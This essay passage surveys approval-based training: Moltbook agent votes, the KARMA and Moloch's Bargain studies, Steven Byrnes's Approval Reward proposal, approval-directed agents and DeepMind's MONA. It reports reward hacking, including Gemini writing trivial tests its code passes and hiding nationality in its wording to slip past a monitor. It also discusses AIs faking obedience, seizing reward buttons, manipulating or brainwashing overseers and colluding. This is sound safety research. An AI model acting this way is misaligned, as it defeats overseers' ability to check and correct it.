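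Manik and Wang used keywords to identify both instructions and warnings. A post on computer security may contain "run" and draw replies containing "risky" without anyone objecting to the post, so some of the apparent warnings may be ordinary discussion.

The complaints about token spam are easier to interpret. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing it in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent complained that every other post was spam and that there were "zero actual conversations".

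Agents on Moltbook seldom answer criticism. Zhang and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, looking for replies that challenged an earlier comment, for example by asking for a source. The challenged author came back to the discussion 1.2% of the time on Moltbook and 40.9% of the time on Reddit. The few agents that returned often gave a substantive correction, so the problem was mostly that agents didn't come back. In a separate controlled test, they found that agents needed to see the criticism itself and not just a notification about it.

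On 14 February the site's operators banned cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community, which worked faster than complaints, at least for a time. Crypto posts there fell by 83%, from about 24,000 a day to 4,200, partly because posting fell overall. After the site changed other rules, they rebounded to more than half of that community's posts.

### Training models on an audience's votes

Karma would become a training signal only if someone collected posts with their scores and used them to retrain the models behind the agents. The votes would also have to depend on the posts' content. A model trained on Moltbook's current votes would learn little about good writing and might learn more about which agents were already popular.

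In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used human votes to train language models. They first trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict whether a comment would score at least 40% as many points as the one it answered. It was right 71% of the time. They then used its predictions as the reward for six language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary chats and another on Reddit conversations.

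| Test | Models that improved with ordinary chats | Models that improved with Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising humour | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Avoiding toxic language | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| General knowledge | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Many of these changes were tiny. Humour scores, for instance, rose by at most 0.03 from about 0.5. Scott and Roberts conclude that rewarding karma consistently makes models less truthful. Their results support this for ordinary chats, but three of the models trained on Reddit conversations became more truthful.

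Adding each comment's community and posting time to the reward model's inputs made its vote predictions more accurate. But a Falcon model trained on those predictions became more toxic and more sycophantic than before training, whereas training with the original reward model had reduced both. The added inputs probably helped the reward model predict popularity without evaluating the comment itself.

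In an earlier experiment with a simulated audience, training for approval increased disinformation in one model and reduced it in another. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models write competing social media posts about news articles, while GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers who chose between them. They then trained each model on the posts that most readers preferred and, in one version, also on the readers' comments. With that version, a Qwen model won 57.5% of contests against the same model without this training, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. A Llama model trained the same way won 52.4%, but its share of posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

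None of these experiments used votes cast by Moltbook's agents. The agents' posts could still end up in future models' training data if developers collect them from the web. Brach and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Moltbook posts without the votes, and its score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 36.6% to as low as 18.7%. Training on a similar amount of Reddit text lowered the score to about 21%, so most of the drop probably came from training on forum posts, whether people or agents wrote them.

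## A proposal to give AI a human-like desire for approval

Karma and reward-model scores depend on what an agent has already written. People can also feel proud or ashamed just by imagining how others would see them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks this explains much of human decency, and is studying whether an AI could have something similar. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he calls the underlying drive Approval Reward.

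### A drive that responds to thoughts

Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of built-in rewards, such as pleasure from eating when hungry. One of these, Approval Reward, makes it pleasant when a friend or someone we admire feels good about us, and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, and it grows with the other person's importance to us. The companion post *Social drives 1* (2025) describes Approval Reward as one of four related rewards, including Sympathy Reward, which responds to how other people feel in general.

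Byrnes argues that this one drive leads people to seek credit and avoid blame, which can make them helpful or make them sugar-coat bad news. It also leads them to seek status, because being admired feels good. And it leads them to follow the norms of people they admire, so 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

Pride comes from imagining approval, which immediately gives a faint version of the pleasure of receiving it. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people imagined approval 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. Over time, this shapes which desires they regard as their own. Someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone may call the reading an addiction if their friends admire walkers, or blame the walks on restlessness if their friends love books.

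People can also take pride in enforcing norms. In Byrnes's example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans may enjoy mocking a stranger in skinny jeans, because the friends would approve if they saw it. Willer and colleagues found that punishing dissent makes a person look sincere, but the person in Byrnes's example may sincerely like the norm and only has to imagine the friends watching.

A commenter objected to this explanation, arguing that punishing rule-breakers wins approval only if people already take punishment as a sign of what the punisher values, so a desire for approval couldn't have started the practice. Byrnes replied that ordinary quarrels could have started it. If Alice wants pizza and her sister demands sushi, Alice may get angry without trying to impress anyone. People learn from such quarrels that anger shows what someone cares about, and can then use anger to impress others.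 The commenter found this plausible but wanted more detail on how a friend comes to feel like an enemy.

The theory has little direct evidence. Byrnes places the circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the groups of neurons involved. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval has reinforced behaviour since early in human history, which supports the general idea but not this particular circuit. The theory may also be too flexible. Byrnes uses it to explain why people save for a car, since they feel proud of saving long before they can buy one. Another commenter objected that a theory this broad could explain almost anything, and couldn't tell what it predicts that other theories don't.

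### Acting well when nobody is watching

Byrnes thinks the drive gives people at least a small push to follow a norm even when they are sure nobody will find out. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't immediately remove the anxiety. He makes this claim only for the short term, and expects some people to break norms once they are confident they can get away with it.

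A reward button, by contrast, rewards a robot only for what its owner sees. Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward by following a rule, and its owner presses a hidden button that gives it 5 units on seeing it follow the rule. Following the rule increases the robot's total reward only if the owner sees it more than one time in five. If the robot can fake obedience without losing any reward, faking always earns 1 unit more than obeying. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes argues that such a robot would learn to want to be noticed following rules, and would take no pride in following them. If it could see the button, it might eventually try to seize it.

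Approval Reward depends on the agent's thoughts as well as on what the owner sees. A robot with this drive would find even the thought of fooling its owner unpleasant, because the owner would disapprove of the plan.

Adam Smith drew the same distinction in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith wrote that people desire "not only praise, but praise-worthiness", meaning that they want to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. In Smith's example, a woman who paints her face should take little pleasure in compliments on her complexion. A button can train a robot to want praise, which it can get by deceiving people. Byrnes's proposal requires an AI that wants to be praiseworthy, which it can't achieve by deceiving anyone.

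Byrnes describes how this could work in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan has to satisfy Hugh as he is now, before Alex fools him. The person whose approval is imagined doesn't have to be present, or even real. Byrnes says people can also take pride in living up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character.

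### What the drive might do for an AI

An AI whose only goal is to cure cancer has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, since the change would make a cure less likely. Pride creates much less resistance to change, because people who admire open-mindedness can be proud of changing their minds. An AI with a similar drive might also, like most people, stop "helping" others in ways they dislike.

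Byrnes adds that human institutions depend on this drive. He guesses that about 99% of people care about following and enforcing norms for their own sake, which gives them a chance of controlling the rest. He guesses that 0% of future human-level AIs will care in this way unless programmers deliberately add the drive, which nobody yet knows how to do.

A desire for approval could also restrain an AI that cares about people's happiness. A powerful AI with Sympathy Reward alone might put everyone on a heroin drip, but one that also cared what people thought of its conduct would have a reason not to.

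Byrnes is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns much as the brain does. He acknowledges that language models already show some of this behaviour because they learned from human writing, but he takes no position on whether it will last as they become more capable. He doesn't expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence, though other researchers dispute this.

By 2026, Byrnes had described several ways the plan could fail. Besides pride, the drive gives people a desire to impress real people in the future. A very powerful AI could satisfy that desire by brainwashing people into adoring it.

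Training on Hugh's approval could also teach an AI to seek approval rather than to be honest, because some of the behaviour Hugh approves of won't be honest. Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because an AI can see people's reactions to how it comes across. He would therefore rather start by giving the AI a strong dislike of being confused. An AI that loved working things out might come to admire people who do this honestly, and then take pride in doing the same. Byrnes prefers this plan to the others he knows of, but still expects it to fail.

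### Whose approval?

Approval affects an agent only if the agent cares about the approver. One commenter pointed out that birds have preferences, but people don't seek their approval. Byrnes's theory already allows for this, since the drive works for friends and admired people but not for enemies. He suggests that designers could make an AI treat everyone as a friend, though removing spite might interfere with how it simulates other people's feelings. The AI would also have to recognise who counts as a person. Otherwise, it could be indifferent to some people or worry about teddy bears.

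An agent that cares about approval can still look for people who give it more easily. Byrnes notes that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers, and that someone whose friends dislike their interests may find new friends. An imagined judge may be even easier to replace. A commenter on Byrnes's December 2025 post described deliberately replacing theirs with a fictional type of person. They reported that they began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and that the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them any more. This is only one person's account, but it describes someone who could still feel pride, though about different things.

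Another commenter asked what would correct the imagined judge if its standards drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes answered that he was offering a clue from human psychology and had no plan for building such an AI. Some people stand by their principles even when the people they care about most despise them for it, so a brain can evidently have such a motive. This doesn't show that engineers could produce it reliably.

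A related worry is that members of a group could collude without any payment by admiring one another as much as possible. Byrnes said he couldn't answer this with full confidence because he doesn't yet fully understand human social instincts.

An AI could also gradually shift people's norms until they approved of whatever it wanted to do. Byrnes replies that an AI with enough foresight to do this could also recognise the pattern in its own behaviour, and its pride in respecting people would give it a reason to stop. He still considers this failure possible, because the outcome depends on how strong that pride is compared with the AI's other goals.

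Finally, the AI may learn its norms from the wrong group. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post imagined many copies of one AI seeking approval from each other instead of from people, so that their values drift together. Byrnes's account makes this plausible, because if teenagers can ignore adults' norms in favour of their friends', AI copies that spend most of their time together could do the same. Making the AI treat people as friends wouldn't prevent this if it admired the other copies more.

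### Asking an overseer about each action

Byrnes uses the example of Alex and Hugh to try to rescue an older idea, approval-directed agents, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

Suppose an honest report would earn a rating of 6, while a manipulative one would persuade the overseer to rate everything 10 from then on. An agent trying to maximise future ratings would choose the manipulative report. An approval-directed agent would predict how the overseer would rate that report today, knowing what it was for. If the predicted rating were 1, the agent would choose the honest report. Christiano also argued that even a crude model of people is enough to avoid the worst mistakes, since predicting that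 people would disapprove of being killed takes little understanding.

Byrnes rejects the training methods that Christiano later proposed for building such agents, and discusses two difficulties that the researcher Abram Demski identified. First, a working agent might consider billions of plans, far too many for a person to rate, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute could be wrong. Second, the overseer may be unable to judge a plan that uses science nobody has taught them. Byrnes doesn't know whether human pride offers a solution to either difficulty.

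Others doubt that the idea is new. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice collects objections, including that choosing the highest-rated action still maximises a score. An agent that searches widely enough could find an action that rates highly only because the agent's model of the overseer is wrong.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with later rewards, discounted by the factor γ. MONA sets γ to 0 and adds the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

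credit = reward now + overseer's approval of this step

The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step in advance.

In one of the tests, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The game ends when a camera detects a block going in. The agent can score with both blocks if it first pushes one in front of the camera to obstruct its view.

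Suppose the intended solution takes 10 steps and earns 0.9, while the trick takes 30 steps and earns 1.7. Ordinary training favours the trick because the move that blocks the camera gets credit for the second point. With MONA, that move earns −0.01 plus the overseer's approval, and the overseer sees no reason to approve of it. The overseer doesn't need to know that the trick exists.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not those of later steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) checked the released results and found that ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to it in none.

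### Tests with language models

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with two steps per task. In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training, which makes the experiment less realistic.

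In the second, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it reached roughly the best score possible without that information.

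The monitor had little to do with this result. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model trained in the ordinary way still hid the information in its tone. The difference arose because MONA gave the first step no credit for the second step's success.

### Why the overseer mustn't wait for the result

This protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues compare several ways of deciding, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

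| What the overseer's approval depends on | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can't use plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| How useful the overseer expects the step to be if the agent continues | Good plans that the overseer doesn't understand get no credit |
| Forecasts from a prediction market or research team | Forecasters may foresee a trick and count it as success |
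| The score when the overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| The score when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | Most of the protection disappears |

They expect the second way to be best in many cases. When they instead based approval on how a frozen model finished the loan task, the trained model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, and the frozen model acted on it.

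This conflicts with a common remedy for sycophancy, letting people rate advice after seeing how it turned out. Such ratings reward the agent for whatever made the result look good, including tricks the overseer never noticed. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge steps in advance and reduce flattery in other ways.

### What judging in advance costs

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rejected it, so MONA would be unlikely to teach it. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most tricks.

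A compromise is to give an action credit for the next few rewards rather than for no later rewards. In Camera Dropbox, this helped when the overseer had poor foresight, but the trick returned when the credit extended too far ahead.

The overseer's judgment is also hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one in small trial runs. The best version never used the trick, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. The agent seems to have learned too little rather than found a new way to cheat.

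MONA doesn't stop an agent from flattering the overseer within a single step. The agent still gains by making the current action look better than it is, and asking it to explain the action first may make this easier. A chatbot trained with MONA would have no incentive to win a user's trust early in a conversation so that its later answers got higher ratings. But if the user likes being agreed with, it could still learn to agree in every answer.
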